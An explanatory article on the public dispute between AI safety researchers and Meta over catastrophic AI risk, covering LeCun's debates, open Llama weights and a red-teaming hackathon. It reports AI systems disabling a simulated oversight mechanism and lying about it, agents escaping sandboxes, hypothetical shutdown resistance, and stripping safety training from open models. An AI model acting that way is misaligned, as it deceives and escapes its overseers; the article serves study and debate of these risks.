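# AI safety researchers' criticism of Meta over catastrophic AI risk

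## What is the dispute between Meta and AI safety researchers about?

Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, is also a large developer of artificial intelligence (AI). Since 2019, members of the AI safety community (the researchers, nonprofits, forum writers and campaigners who work to prevent catastrophe from advanced AI) have argued with the company in public. They disagree about whether advanced AI could cause mass deaths or escape human control, and how a company that builds it should behave while experts disagree about the danger. Meta also has many critics over privacy, children's safety and political disinformation, but those disputes are separate.

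The critics make three complaints. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until the end of 2025, publicly dismissed the idea that AI threatens human survival. Meta let anyone download its most powerful models, the Llama series, which critics say left it with no way to stop people who misuse them. Critics also judged Meta's written safety policy, the Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, too weak. Meta's side disputes all three complaints. LeCun was far from the only expert to doubt the extinction scenarios. Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg argues that open release makes AI safer and spreads power more widely. The company also rewrote its safety policy in 2026.

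### Kinds of risk

Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI contributes to mass deaths or comparable damage. Researchers have no agreed threshold, but California has written one into law. SB 53, a state law of September 2025 (text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), sets the threshold at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a highly capable model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carries out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft with no meaningful human oversight; or evades the control of its developer or user. Brookings, a Washington think tank, counts Meta among the roughly five to eight companies that the law covers. Safety researchers are mostly concerned with disasters much larger than 50 casualties.

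Existential risk is the chance of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. An engineered pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's population would be a catastrophe, but not an existential one if the survivors could rebuild. The distinction matters because someone can think extinction is far-fetched and still not want a chatbot to guide an amateur through growing a pathogen.

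Disasters of either size could result from misuse or from loss of control. In misuse, people deliberately use an AI system to cause harm. For example, a criminal gang could have a model write software that locks up a hospital's computers, then demand a ransom. Loss of control can happen without anyone intending harm. For example, a company might put an AI system in charge of its servers and give it a target to meet. If engineers later tried to switch it off, the system could copy itself to machines they cannot reach, because it cannot meet the target once it is off.

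The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) reserves "loss of control" for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. More than 100 experts guided the report, and Meta was among the companies that reviewed it. According to the report, a system would have to be able to undermine human control, tend to do so, and be deployed where it has the opportunity. Researchers have already seen some of this behaviour in laboratories. When told to achieve a goal "at all costs", some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. Experts interpret such results very differently. Some consider human extinction a plausible outcome, while others expect that AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

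### What it means to publish a model's weights

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, consists mostly of numbers called weights. During training, the developer's software repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model turns inputs into useful outputs. Muse Spark Open, one of Meta's newest models, has 816 billion weights, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). Anyone with the file of weights and a powerful enough computer can run their own copy of the model without anything further from the developer.

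A developer can keep that file on its own servers, so that users reach the model only through an app or a programming interface, or it can post the file for download. A model with open weights is one whose file anyone can download, run and alter. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic kept their models on their own servers, TIME reported in July 2024, while Meta offered Llama for download. The choice determines who can do what afterwards:

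| | Open weights | Access through the company's servers |
|---|---|---|
| Who can alter the model? | Anyone with a copy | The developer; some developers also sell customers limited retraining |
| Who can monitor its use? | Nobody, if the user runs it privately | The developer, which can also bar users |
| Who can withdraw or repair it? | Nobody can recall existing copies, and users may ignore an updated version | The developer, for all users at once |

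The critics worry most that people will alter the models. Developers use safety training to teach their models to refuse harmful requests, such as one for help with a nerve agent. Someone who has the weights can undo the refusals by training the model a little further on examples they choose. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that many users have neither the skill nor the motive to do this, but they worry about the few who are highly motivated. Sites that host models, such as Hugging Face, can take down a dangerous copy, which deters casual users but doesn't affect copies that people have already saved. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of open-weight models as an international problem because the risks cross borders and nobody can reverse a release.

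The freedom to alter a model also makes open weights valuable. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A university or small firm that could never spend that much can adapt a finished model to a neglected language or to medical note-taking, and it can do this on its own machines without sending sensitive records to another company. Open weights also let safety researchers study the model directly and look for flaws that its developer missed.

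Much of the argument about Llama is therefore about marginal risk, the harm a model adds beyond what people could already do with other tools, such as a search engine. SB 53 contains a version of this idea. It does not count a model's output towards catastrophic risk if the same information is publicly available, in substantially similar form, from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. Information available only from a rival's chatbot does not qualify for this exemption. Bengio and colleagues use a looser test that also compares a new release with existing models. They see a weakness in this test, because each release may add only a little risk but the increases can add up to a great deal.

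Llama is not fully open source, although Meta and much of the press called it that. Its licence restricts what users may do, while open-source licences normally place few conditions on users. A fully open model would also include the training data and code, but Meta released code only for running the models, not for training them.

### Who the critics are

The critics have no common organisation or programme. The academics include Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, who chaired the international report, Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. Bengio and Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with LeCun, who disagrees with them about the risk of extinction. Much of the detailed criticism of Meta came from less prominent people writing on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two websites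 where the AI safety community often debates. In September 2023, a small group protested outside Meta's San Francisco office against the release of Llama's weights.

Most of the quotations in the press came from nonprofits, and their concerns differed. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group Control AI, told TIME that to cause a catastrophe, an attacker has to get lucky only once, while defenders must succeed every time. For example, a virus can kill within days, but a treatment can take years to develop. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit focused on AI risk, worried more about authoritarian governments using Llama for their own purposes, and about poorer countries with weak institutions and little defence against AI-assisted cyberattacks.

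The critics' most awkward allies work for rival AI developers. In March 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, called the company's earlier openness "wrong" and predicted that within a few years everyone would see that open-sourcing AI "is just not wise" (Confino, 2023, *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta's A.I. models open source*). But OpenAI sells access to its models, and free downloads undercut that business. Zuckerberg has suggested that this conflict of interest may explain why closed developers warn about openness. His suspicion is reasonable, but it doesn't refute their argument, and it hardly applies to critics who have nothing to sell.

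The AI safety community has never agreed on whether developers should release model weights openly. Some campaigners oppose releasing the weights of any advanced model. Many governance researchers want developers to test each model and release its weights only if it proves safe. Bengio and colleagues lean towards this position. They accept that the benefits of release may outweigh the risks for a model too weak to be dangerous, and they want developers to test what a model can do after a hostile user has retrained it. OpenAI ran roughly this kind of test before August 2025, when it released its first open-weight language models since 2019. It retrained the models as an attacker might and reported that the altered versions stayed below its threshold for high-risk capability. Other safety researchers depend on open models for their daily work, so a general ban would hurt them.

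### Meta's AI organisation

Meta's AI effort began as a research lab run along academic lines. LeCun, a professor at New York University, joined what was then Facebook in December 2013 as founding director of the lab, FAIR, now short for Fundamental AI Research, according to Fortune (2025). Meta's *Celebrating 10 years of FAIR* (2023) presents open research as the lab's defining practice, so the company had a culture of publishing its work well before it had a chatbot. LeCun led FAIR for five years and then spent seven as chief AI scientist, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun leaves Meta to launch new AI startup*. Although that title made him Meta's best-known voice on AI, his opinions were not necessarily company policy, and Zuckerberg announced and defended the major releases.

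Meta released the first Llama model in February 2023. Llama 2 followed in July, free for research and most commercial use. A year later, Meta released a much larger Llama that it described as the first open model level with the best in the world. Zuckerberg published a long letter defending openness the same day.

In June 2025 Mark Zuckerberg reorganised Meta's AI teams. A new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, combined FAIR, the product groups and the Llama teams with a new lab to develop the next generation of models, according to an internal memo obtained by Fortune (2025). (Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual work.) The division is led by Alexandr Wang, who founded the data-labelling company Scale AI and became Meta's first chief AI officer (Meta, *Alexandr Wang*). LeCun regarded the new emphasis on large language models as a dead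 end, and his influence shrank. On 19 November 2025 he told colleagues that he would leave to start his own company (Bloomberg, *Meta AI Pioneer LeCun Announces Exit, Plans New Startup*, 2025). Meta planned to be a partner in the venture.

Meta released the division's first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026 but kept its weights private. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) called this a pivot from the company's earlier strategy. In August, however, Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model small enough for a home computer, under a permissive licence (Davison, 2026, *Meta launches open AI model*). Meta released Muse Wonder, its most capable model yet, on 12 October. Constantin's *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* (2026) noted that Meta had not said whether it would publish the weights, and described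 the company as keeping its flagship closed while opening its small model. Three days later, Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, which is about 27 times the size of Glimmer.

The main dates are these:

- **December 2013:** LeCun joins Facebook to found FAIR.
- **2019:** LeCun and AI safety researchers, Russell among them, argue in public over whether advanced AI would seek power.
- **February and July 2023:** Meta releases Llama, then Llama 2.
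- **July 2024:** Meta releases its largest Llama to date, with Zuckerberg's letter on openness.
- **February 2025:** Meta publishes its Frontier AI Framework.
- **June 2025:** Zuckerberg creates Meta Superintelligence Labs under Wang.
- **September 2025:** California enacts SB 53.
- **November 2025:** LeCun announces his departure.
- **April 2026:** Meta releases Muse Spark without its weights and replaces the Frontier AI Framework.
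- **August to October 2026:** Meta publishes the weights of Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark Open, and releases Muse Wonder.

### What would count as traction

Several of the changes on these dates look like concessions to the critics, but they count as traction only if Meta would not have made them without the criticism. That is hard to establish, as the replacement policy of April 2026 shows. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced a new section on loss of control, a danger that safety researchers had warned the company about for years. But SB 53 already required large developers to publish a policy on catastrophic risks, and the law's definition of those risks includes a model that evades its developer's control. Meta may have acted because of the law, because its models had become more capable, or because its critics had persuaded someone. If campaigners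 helped get the law passed and Meta acted because of it, that would count as traction too.

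## Why did Meta's chief AI scientist reject existential risk, and how did researchers answer him?

Yann LeCun expects machines to eventually surpass human intelligence in every field, but he rejects the idea that people would then lose control of them. In June 2023 he called the supposed threat to humanity "preposterously ridiculous" (Fortune, 2023). In October 2026, nine months after leaving Meta, he still had "zero concerns" about extinction (Forlini, 2026). He has given several reasons over the years, and a reader can accept some without accepting others.

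### Intelligence without a drive to dominate

LeCun's oldest argument is that people overestimate the danger of an AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. He and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made it in "Don't Fear the Terminator", a short article published in Scientific American in September 2019. Humans have both traits, they argued, but the drive to dominate comes from our evolution as a social species with hierarchies. LeCun pointed to orangutans, which are clever but solitary and don't try to dominate one another. Computers didn't evolve that way, so the argument goes, and an AI would have only the drives its designers gave it. He later wrote that AI assistants would have "hardwired drives to submit and not dominate". Futurism reported this remark along with complaints about the remark's politics.

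The best reply is instrumental convergence, the claim that systems with very different goals would seek the same means, such as resources and staying switched on. Suppose a company tells an AI system to make as much money as possible on the stock market. The system can't trade if someone shuts it down, and it could trade better with more computers. It therefore has a reason to resist shutdown and acquire computers, even though nobody gave it a drive to survive or to rule.

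Stuart Russell expressed this mathematically when LeCun posted the article on Facebook. A LessWrong user preserved the discussion as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* (2019). Russell imagined a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. He modeled this as a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent knows the probability of each action's outcomes and chooses the actions with the highest average reward. A human might switch the robot off on the way, and the robot has a button that switches off the human.

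Let the coffee be worth 1, and let *p* be the chance that the human intervenes. If the robot leaves the human alone, its average reward is 1 − *p*. If it presses the button, its reward is 1. Pressing the button is better whenever *p* is above zero, and this result doesn't depend on the robot having any hatred or survival instinct.

Bengio asked LeCun to respond, and LeCun made five points. Once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no reason to protect itself, so its owner can turn it off. A designer would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a very powerful machine an open-ended goal with no safeguards. The designer would also have to be incompetent to leave no way of adding safeguards later. Even a superintelligent machine is a physical object that people can attack, just as a virus can kill a far more intelligent human. Finally, people could build a second AI purely to neutralise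 the first, and LeCun thought the specialist would always win if it had similar computing power.

The point about safeguards is the strongest of these, and Russell's own model supports it. If the designer subtracts a penalty *c* from the robot's reward for pressing the button, pressing earns 1 − *c*. The robot then presses only if *c* is smaller than *p*, so a large enough penalty protects the human. LeCun compared Russell's robot to a car without brakes, which would certainly kill people, and asked why anyone would build one.

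But a penalty covers only the actions the designer thought of. Zador unintentionally gave an example. He argued that killing people would rarely be a robot's best strategy, because people retaliate, and that an all-powerful robot could just as well put an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell answered that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things safety researchers are trying to avoid. The designer would need another penalty for the force field, and more for hiding the switch or talking the owner out of using it. Richard Mallah, another participant, thought there were too many such caveats to write them all into an objective. He added that companies have strong financial reasons to release a system before it is safe enough.

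### Correcting mistakes as they appear

LeCun didn't think designers had to foresee everything. Early jetliners lost wings and early cars had no seat belts, and engineers fixed both problems. Societies shape children through education, and people and corporations through laws. He argued that machines should be easier to shape because engineers can change their objectives directly. His example was his employer, Facebook, which had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier.

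Russell said this proved his case. Facebook's platform wasn't especially smart, but it reached billions of people for hours every day, and the company had given it the wrong objective. Competent engineers had made the mistake that LeCun expected only from stupid ones. Still, Facebook noticed and changed the objective, as LeCun had said would happen, so the example partly supports both men. Repairing a system after the damage appears is good enough for clickbait, but it doesn't help if the first serious failure is irreversible or the system can block the repair.

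LeCun went further and wrote that existential threats "have to be explicitly designed as such". Russell countered with climate change. He wrote that nobody set up fossil-fuel companies to endanger humanity, but that in pursuing profit they planned decades ahead and outwitted everyone else. Whether climate change is an existential threat is debatable, but Russell's example is still a good reply to LeCun because climate change is an enormous harm that nobody designed.

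Bengio kept trying to find the source of the disagreement. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing all of the roughly eight billion people alive amounts to an average of eight million deaths, so two people could agree on the odds and still disagree about whether to worry.

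LeCun also proposed that if an AI became too clever for humans to set its objectives, an equally powerful AI could set them. He compared this to a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network judges the output of another. Bengio replied that such judges tend to be biased. If the judge stays fixed while the other network trains against it, that network ends up producing a single kind of output that the judge is biased towards. He thought this showed how much research remained, and he was hopeful about it.

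By the end, LeCun had listed the points on which he thought they agreed. These were that nobody can predict every consequence of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to update a machine's objectives and must do so when harm emerges. He thought the remaining risk was accidentally building a machine with a bad objective that people could not modify and enough power to threaten everyone. Bengio worried that people would have less warning as systems became more capable, because the systems would find more ways to exploit the gaps in their objectives and each mistake would do more harm.

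Alex Turner, a researcher who was working on a mathematical theory of power-seeking at the time, later called the debate "really, really confused". He often agreed with Russell and Bengio and thought LeCun and Zador had some good points, but he believed all four were arguing about the wrong question. It is easy to invent objectives that make disabling the human the best choice, and others that don't. Turner wanted them to specify an environment and the objectives an AI might plausibly have, then ask how likely it is that seeking power would be the best strategy. Alternatively, they could have asked how likely training is to produce a system that seeks power.

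Turner later found that his own framework was also at fault for treating reward as the system's goal, as Russell did with the coffee. In training, reward mostly determines how the software adjusts the system's parameters, and the resulting system may not pursue reward at all. Russell's calculation is correct for a perfect reward-maximiser, but whether engineers are building anything like one is an empirical question. LeCun had raised a version of that question in the thread. He noted that the AI systems of 2019 learned in advance and then carried out their task without regard to the objective, so they could not devise new strategies for it in the real world.

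### Sudden takeoff and the uses of corporate law

In April 2023 LeCun argued on Twitter with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who expects superhuman AI to kill everyone unless researchers first solve problems that they are nowhere near solving. Much of Yudkowsky's early writing described a "hard takeoff", in which an AI improves itself from roughly human ability to overwhelming superiority in a very short time. LeCun called this "utterly impossible". The case for his view is that an AI trying to improve itself would still need chips, electricity and time to run experiments, and people control all of these.

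LeCun argued that if progress is gradual, engineers will see weak systems fail before anyone builds strong ones. He concluded that, at worst, nobody would be able to make a system safe, and so nobody would deploy it. He thought debating the safety of human-level AI before anyone had a half-credible design for it was like debating the sex of angels.

He also argued that people can govern entities more capable than any individual, because corporate law already keeps corporations roughly in line with the public interest. Yudkowsky doubted that corporations are superhuman in the way that matters. Meta's employees, all armed with spears, could easily overrun one defender with a spear, but he wasn't sure that all of them together were more brilliant in every respect than John von Neumann, the twentieth-century mathematician. Regulators have never had to deal with a company that could out-think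 all the regulators combined. Other critics added that corporations are a poor example of successful control. The East India Company raised its own armies and ruled a large share of the world's population before the law restrained it.

The exchange soon became personal. LeCun accused Yudkowsky of harming frightened teenagers, and Yudkowsky answered that LeCun worked for Facebook, which had itself contributed to plenty of teenage depression.

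LeCun may well be right about the hard takeoff. AI systems now do part of the work of building their successors, yet no developer has reported a leap from ordinary to overwhelming ability within days. That is some evidence for his view, but a few years of experience is far too little to show that a hard takeoff is "utterly impossible." The critics' argument also doesn't depend on a sudden takeoff. A loss of control that took two years would be just as bad if companies saw the warning signs and kept going. LeCun assumed that companies would stop, but Yudkowsky had no confidence that they would, so the two disagreed about institutions such as Meta as much as about technology.

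### The Munk Debate

Two months later, on 22 June 2023, LeCun defended his position at the Munk Debate in Toronto, where the motion was that AI research and development poses an existential threat. He and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argued against Bengio and Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who supported the motion.

Von Wendt (2023), in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, pointed out that LeCun and Mitchell had little in common beyond their conclusion. Mitchell considered superhuman AI a distant prospect and thought that talk of extinction distracted from present harms. LeCun accepted that superhuman AI was possible in the foreseeable future, though important pieces were missing, and said that people would keep it under control. He thought AI was about as unlikely to wipe out humanity as an asteroid.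 Tegmark put the risk from AI above 10%. Von Wendt first attributed a similar estimate to Bengio, but Bengio corrected him, saying that his figure of 10% to 50% was for the arrival of superhuman AI and came from a show of hands at a workshop.

LeCun said that there was no existential risk because engineers would make AI safe. This partly missed the point made by Bengio and Tegmark, who wanted people to admit the risk so that engineers would do that work. The two sides disagreed more clearly about misuse. LeCun expected well-meaning people to have better AI than criminals and to use it to defeat them, while Bengio and Tegmark saw misuse as another existential threat.

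Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion that AI posed an existential threat and 33% opposed it, and 92% said they might change their minds. The voting system failed at the end, so the organisers collected the second vote by email. An early count had support falling to 61%, but the final tally was 64% to 36%, a change that Munk Debates (2023) put at 3 percentage points. LeCun and Mitchell won because the debate goes to whichever side gains votes, although most voters still supported the motion. It isn't known how many people answered the email, and a shift this small could come entirely from differences in who replied.

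### A machine with built-in objectives

LeCun had a particular design in mind when he said that engineers would keep AI under control. He described it in a 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, and presented it as "objective-driven AI" in lecture slides (LeCun, 2023). A perception module estimates the current state of the world, a world model predicts what would follow from each possible action, and a cost module scores the predicted results. An actor module then searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest cost, while a configurator adjusts the other modules to the task. Such a machine would work through the consequences before acting, whereas a language model produces its answer one fragment of text at a time.

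The cost module contains the machine's values. For a predicted state *s*, the total cost is *C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)*. The first term, the intrinsic cost, is hard-wired and measures the machine's immediate discomfort as a single number, which is high for pain or danger and low for pleasant states. The second term comes from a trainable critic, which learns from experience to predict future intrinsic cost so that the machine can judge plans with distant results.

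Engineers would write guardrails into the machine's cost function alongside the task. The paper suggests, for example, a high cost when a robot wields a dangerous tool and a low one when it sees that people nearby are happy. People can often talk a language model out of its refusals, but LeCun's machine would only minimise its cost, so it could not choose a plan that broke a guardrail if doing so raised the cost enough. This is an attraction of the design, provided that the cost measures what its designers intended.

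Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies brain-like AI, doubted that it would. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2023) shared many of LeCun's assumptions about the architecture but argued that choosing the intrinsic costs was the hard part. LeCun's paper lists hunger, pain and curiosity as candidates. A robot that finds a low battery unpleasant, and realises that people might decline to recharge it, has a reason to secure its own electricity supply. Dropping hunger from the list wouldn't solve this, because the machine may need curiosity to learn at all, and even a wish to design better solar cells gives it reasons to seek resources and avoid interference.

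The paper relies on social drives to make the machine kind, but describes them in only a few phrases. Byrnes tried to work out how engineers might build such a drive. They could record video from a robot's cameras and pay people to rate whether someone nearby in each frame is happy, in pain or praising the robot. They could then train a neural network to predict the ratings, freeze it and install it in the intrinsic cost. A robot with this module could earn an almost perfect score by strapping people to beds and giving them heroin until they thanked it.

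Byrnes meant that outcome as an illustration of a technical problem, not an exact prediction. The frozen network has to score situations that look nothing like the frames people rated, and the critic has to judge plans that nobody has ever tried, so both will make mistakes. Because the machine searches for the plan with the best predicted score, it will tend to find plans that the network or the critic wrongly rates as excellent. Bengio raised a similar objection about a fixed judge in 2019. Researchers had not learned to prevent such failures even in far simpler systems.

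LeCun also writes in his paper that the intrinsic cost must be immutable, so that the machine's behaviour doesn't drift. That is hard to reconcile with what he told Russell in 2019, that people must be able to update a machine's objectives whenever harm appears. Engineers could still replace the module between versions, and retrain the critic in the meantime. But the machine would have to cooperate, or at least be unable to resist, and that was the point in dispute.

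A reader objected that the cost module would receive the machine's internal representation of a scene instead of raw video. Byrnes conceded that this might ease one of the two problems, but then people would have to rate internal states they can't interpret. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023) suggested changes to the design that might meet his objections. Byrnes thinks a solution probably exists, since some people are kind and their brains must produce kindness somehow. His main objection was that LeCun was treating the machine's motives as one detail among many, when anyone creating what amounts to a new intelligent species should settle them before going any further. Nobody has built LeCun's machine at anything near human level, so neither man's prediction has been tested.

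### The case against language models

LeCun's fourth argument, which is easier to check, is that large language models can't reach human-level intelligence, however large they become. This matters for safety because most of the alarm since 2023 has been about these models. He made the point in *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)* (2023), a conversation in which he and Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, opposed a proposed six-month halt to training the most powerful models. The Decoder reported that he later advised students who wanted to build the next generation of AI not to work on language models.

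LeCun's best reason is that text contains too little information about the world, as he explained in a 2024 podcast interview excerpted in *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*. A leading model of the time had trained on about 20 trillion bytes of text, which would take a person well over 100,000 years to read. LeCun estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about 50 times as much data through the eyes. This would explain why a child understands that unsupported objects fall, while a model that can pass a law exam makes odd mistakes about the physical world. His team at Meta had some evidence for learning from video instead. V-JEPA, a model trained on videos, did much better on tests of intuitive physics than the multimodal language models it was compared with, and it needed far less training data.

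In talks from the same period he also gave a mathematical argument that long chains of reasoning by language models should almost always fail. A language model writes its answer in small pieces called tokens. If each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer irrecoverably off course, an answer of *n* tokens stays correct with probability (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If *e* is one in a thousand, a thousand-token answer would be right 37% of the time and a five-thousand-token answer less than 1% of the time.

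LeCun's argument from accumulating errors was wrong, at least for tasks in which a model can check its work. His formula assumes that a model can never recover from an error, but current models write out their reasoning, run code, detect failures and try again. By late 2026, systems built on language models could finish programming tasks that take a skilled person a day or more. They had also proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, with computers checking every step.

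His argument about the physical world has held up better. Answers in mathematics and programming are easy to check, and success there doesn't prove that a language model could run a household or a laboratory. Difficulty with physical tasks may limit what these systems can do without making them much less dangerous. A model that can't load a dishwasher may still be able to break into a hospital's network. Some safety researchers share LeCun's doubts about language models and worry about whatever replaces them.

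The disagreement over language models is also the best public explanation for LeCun's departure from Meta, which was investing more and more in them. When he announced that he was leaving, he wrote that he wanted to continue his own research programme, Advanced Machine Intelligence, at a new company (Channels TV, 2025). SiliconANGLE's *Meta Chief AI Scientist Yann Lecun exits company* (2025) described reports of chaos inside Meta's AI division and noted that he hadn't said whether this had influenced him. He gave no reasons related to his critics in the AI safety community. By December he was in talks to raise money for the company, AMI Labs, at a valuation of about $3.5 billion (Smith, 2025). It would build world models, the kind of system he had proposed in 2022.

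### When the safeguards failed

In 2019 LeCun said that no competent designer would build a powerful machine without adequate safeguards. In 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. LeCun blamed leaky sandboxes, according to Constantin (2026), in *'I think he's completely deluded'*. A sandbox is an environment where developers can run software without letting it affect anything outside.

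This is a sensible account of how the agents got out, and it suggests an ordinary engineering remedy, but it is less helpful to his 2019 argument. The two companies employ many people who worry about exactly this kind of failure, and their safeguards, the brakes in his comparison, still failed. A hole in the sandbox also doesn't explain why an agent would use it. One explanation, from instrumental convergence, is that something outside was useful for the task. A more mundane one is that an agent told to break into computers doesn't distinguish well between a practice target and a real one.

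The laboratory models described in the international report by Bengio and colleagues come closer to Russell's coffee robot, because they disabled a simulated oversight mechanism. The researchers had set up the situation and urged the models to pursue the goal, so the result isn't a measure of how often a model would do this in normal use. But it counts against the idea that a machine would have to be designed to resist control, since nobody built these models to defeat oversight and they did so because it served the goal.

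LeCun's more reassuring claims remain untested. Engineers can still shut down and retrain today's systems, but that is weak evidence that they could do the same with a system far more capable than themselves. The guardian AI that he says would defeat a rogue one "every time" is also hypothetical, and it would need to be trustworthy itself. But nobody has observed the kind of AI that the critics' worst scenarios require, one that persistently seeks power across many different tasks.

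### Who would control AI

LeCun's last argument is that his critics fear the wrong catastrophe. In October 2023 he accused rival executives Sam Altman (OpenAI), Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind) and Dario Amodei (Anthropic) of "fear-mongering" and "massive corporate lobbying." He believed they wanted regulations that would shut out competitors. If they succeeded, a few companies would control AI, an outcome he called a catastrophe in Tech Newsday's *Meta's chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* (2023). The worry is serious because, if people come to get most of their information through AI assistants, whoever controls the assistants will have great influence over what they believe. This worry is also a large part of why LeCun supports open models.

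Bengio shares the concern about concentrated power. In the 2019 thread, he had already argued against letting any person, company or AI gain too much power, and worried that a power-hungry person might unleash a dangerous system. But he didn't see this as a reason to stop worrying about loss of control. Spreading AI among thousands of companies would prevent a monopoly without making any of their systems easier to control.

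LeCun's attacks became harsher after he left Meta. In the October 2026 interview he called Amodei "deluded" and effective altruism, a movement that has supplied much of the AI safety community's money and staff, "super toxic". On 22 November he wrote on X that Amodei had been "hyping the dangers" since GPT-2 so that governments would outlaw open models and he could stay in control. He called this a new form of medieval obscurantism and compared it to the Ottoman Empire's ban on printing in Arabic, according to Faisal's *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud* (2026). Later in the thread he described Amodei's circle as a messianic cult that wanted to save humanity from itself, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *图灵奖得主锐评Anthropic掌门人* (2026). Anthropic replied that it had never sought a ban.

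GPT-2 is LeCun's best evidence. OpenAI developed this language model in 2019, when Amodei was its vice-president of research, and at first withheld the full version for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news. Cornell researchers later found that readers rated the credibility of the full version's output at 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for a version half the size that OpenAI had already released. Withholding the full version had therefore protected the public from very little. But OpenAI released it before the end of 2019, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to make open models illegal.

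LeCun's post responded to a video of Amodei's July 2023 testimony to a US Senate committee. Amodei had told the senators that developers can no longer monitor or correct a model after releasing it without controls. LeCun wrote about Amodei's motives and did not answer that argument.

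## Was it dangerous to let anyone download Llama?

There is no public record of anyone using Llama to cause mass deaths or comparable damage, and the versions that Meta released in 2023 and 2024 were probably too weak to help much with either. Most critics in the AI safety community were more worried about later models. Their argument went like this:

1. Nobody can take back a model after people have downloaded it. This applied to the first Llama as much as it does to any future model.
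2. Anyone with a copy can cheaply remove the model's safety training. This also applied from the start.
3. Models will keep improving, and sooner or later one will give real help to people who want to kill on a large scale. This is a forecast about future models.
4. Each release that does no visible harm makes the next one easier to justify, so companies will still be publishing weights when a dangerous model arrives. This is a complaint about what Meta did in 2023 and 2024, but the harm it predicts lies in the future.

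Supporters of open models mostly accept the first two steps and disagree with the critics mainly about the forecast and the precedent. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) agrees that nobody can recall a released model and that users can undo its safety training, but points out that a similar problem arises when companies let customers retrain closed models. Its 25 authors included Joelle Pineau, a vice-president of AI research at Meta.

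### A leak and a letter from the Senate

In February 2023 Meta offered the first Llama for download only to researchers it had approved, but within days the full model was on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. GZERO Media reported that LeCun had proposed the open approach while attention was on OpenAI's ChatGPT. Meta's lawyers warned that criminals and foreign adversaries might use the model and that regulators would take an interest, but Zuckerberg sided with LeCun.

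In a June letter (U.S. Senate, 2023), Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, told Zuckerberg that Meta should have known the model would spread and appeared not to have assessed the risk in any meaningful way. As an example, they said that when a user asked for a note from someone pretending to be a person's son in need of money, ChatGPT refused and Llama wrote it. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, whether it had considered giving them access through its own servers instead, and whether it had any policy on when a model should stay private.

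Senators Blumenthal and Hawley were worried about spam, fraud, malware and harassment rather than extinction. The incidents they cited were minor. People had used Llama to automate their Tinder conversations, and Stanford researchers had withdrawn a chatbot built on it because it gave false and troubling answers. The senators' letter acknowledged that outside experts can find and fix weaknesses in an open model, and that open models could stop a few corporations from dominating the field. But they thought that, at this stage, companies could respond to abuse better with a closed model.

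VentureBeat reported that Zuckerberg declined to comment on the letter beyond reaffirming Meta's commitment to open science. It also quoted experts who saw the letter as a threat to open-source AI. Six weeks later, Meta released Llama 2 to the general public. The leak no longer mattered much because Meta had stopped trying to choose who could have the weights.

### The hackathon

*Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, October 2023) is the best-known attempt to show that letting anyone download Llama was dangerous. The researchers wanted to find out what would happen if a company published a much more capable model with excellent safeguards. No such model existed, so they used Llama 2 as a stand-in. They told participants to state their murderous intentions so openly that even Llama 2's ordinary safety training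 would catch them.

Seventeen people took part, from complete beginners to graduate students in biology. Each played a bioterrorist trying to work out how to obtain a virus that had caused a past pandemic. The researchers picked a virus that was very unlikely to cause another pandemic because most people now have some immunity to it. Participants questioned Meta's own version of Llama 2 and a version without the safety training, made for about $200. They could also search the web for papers that the models mentioned.

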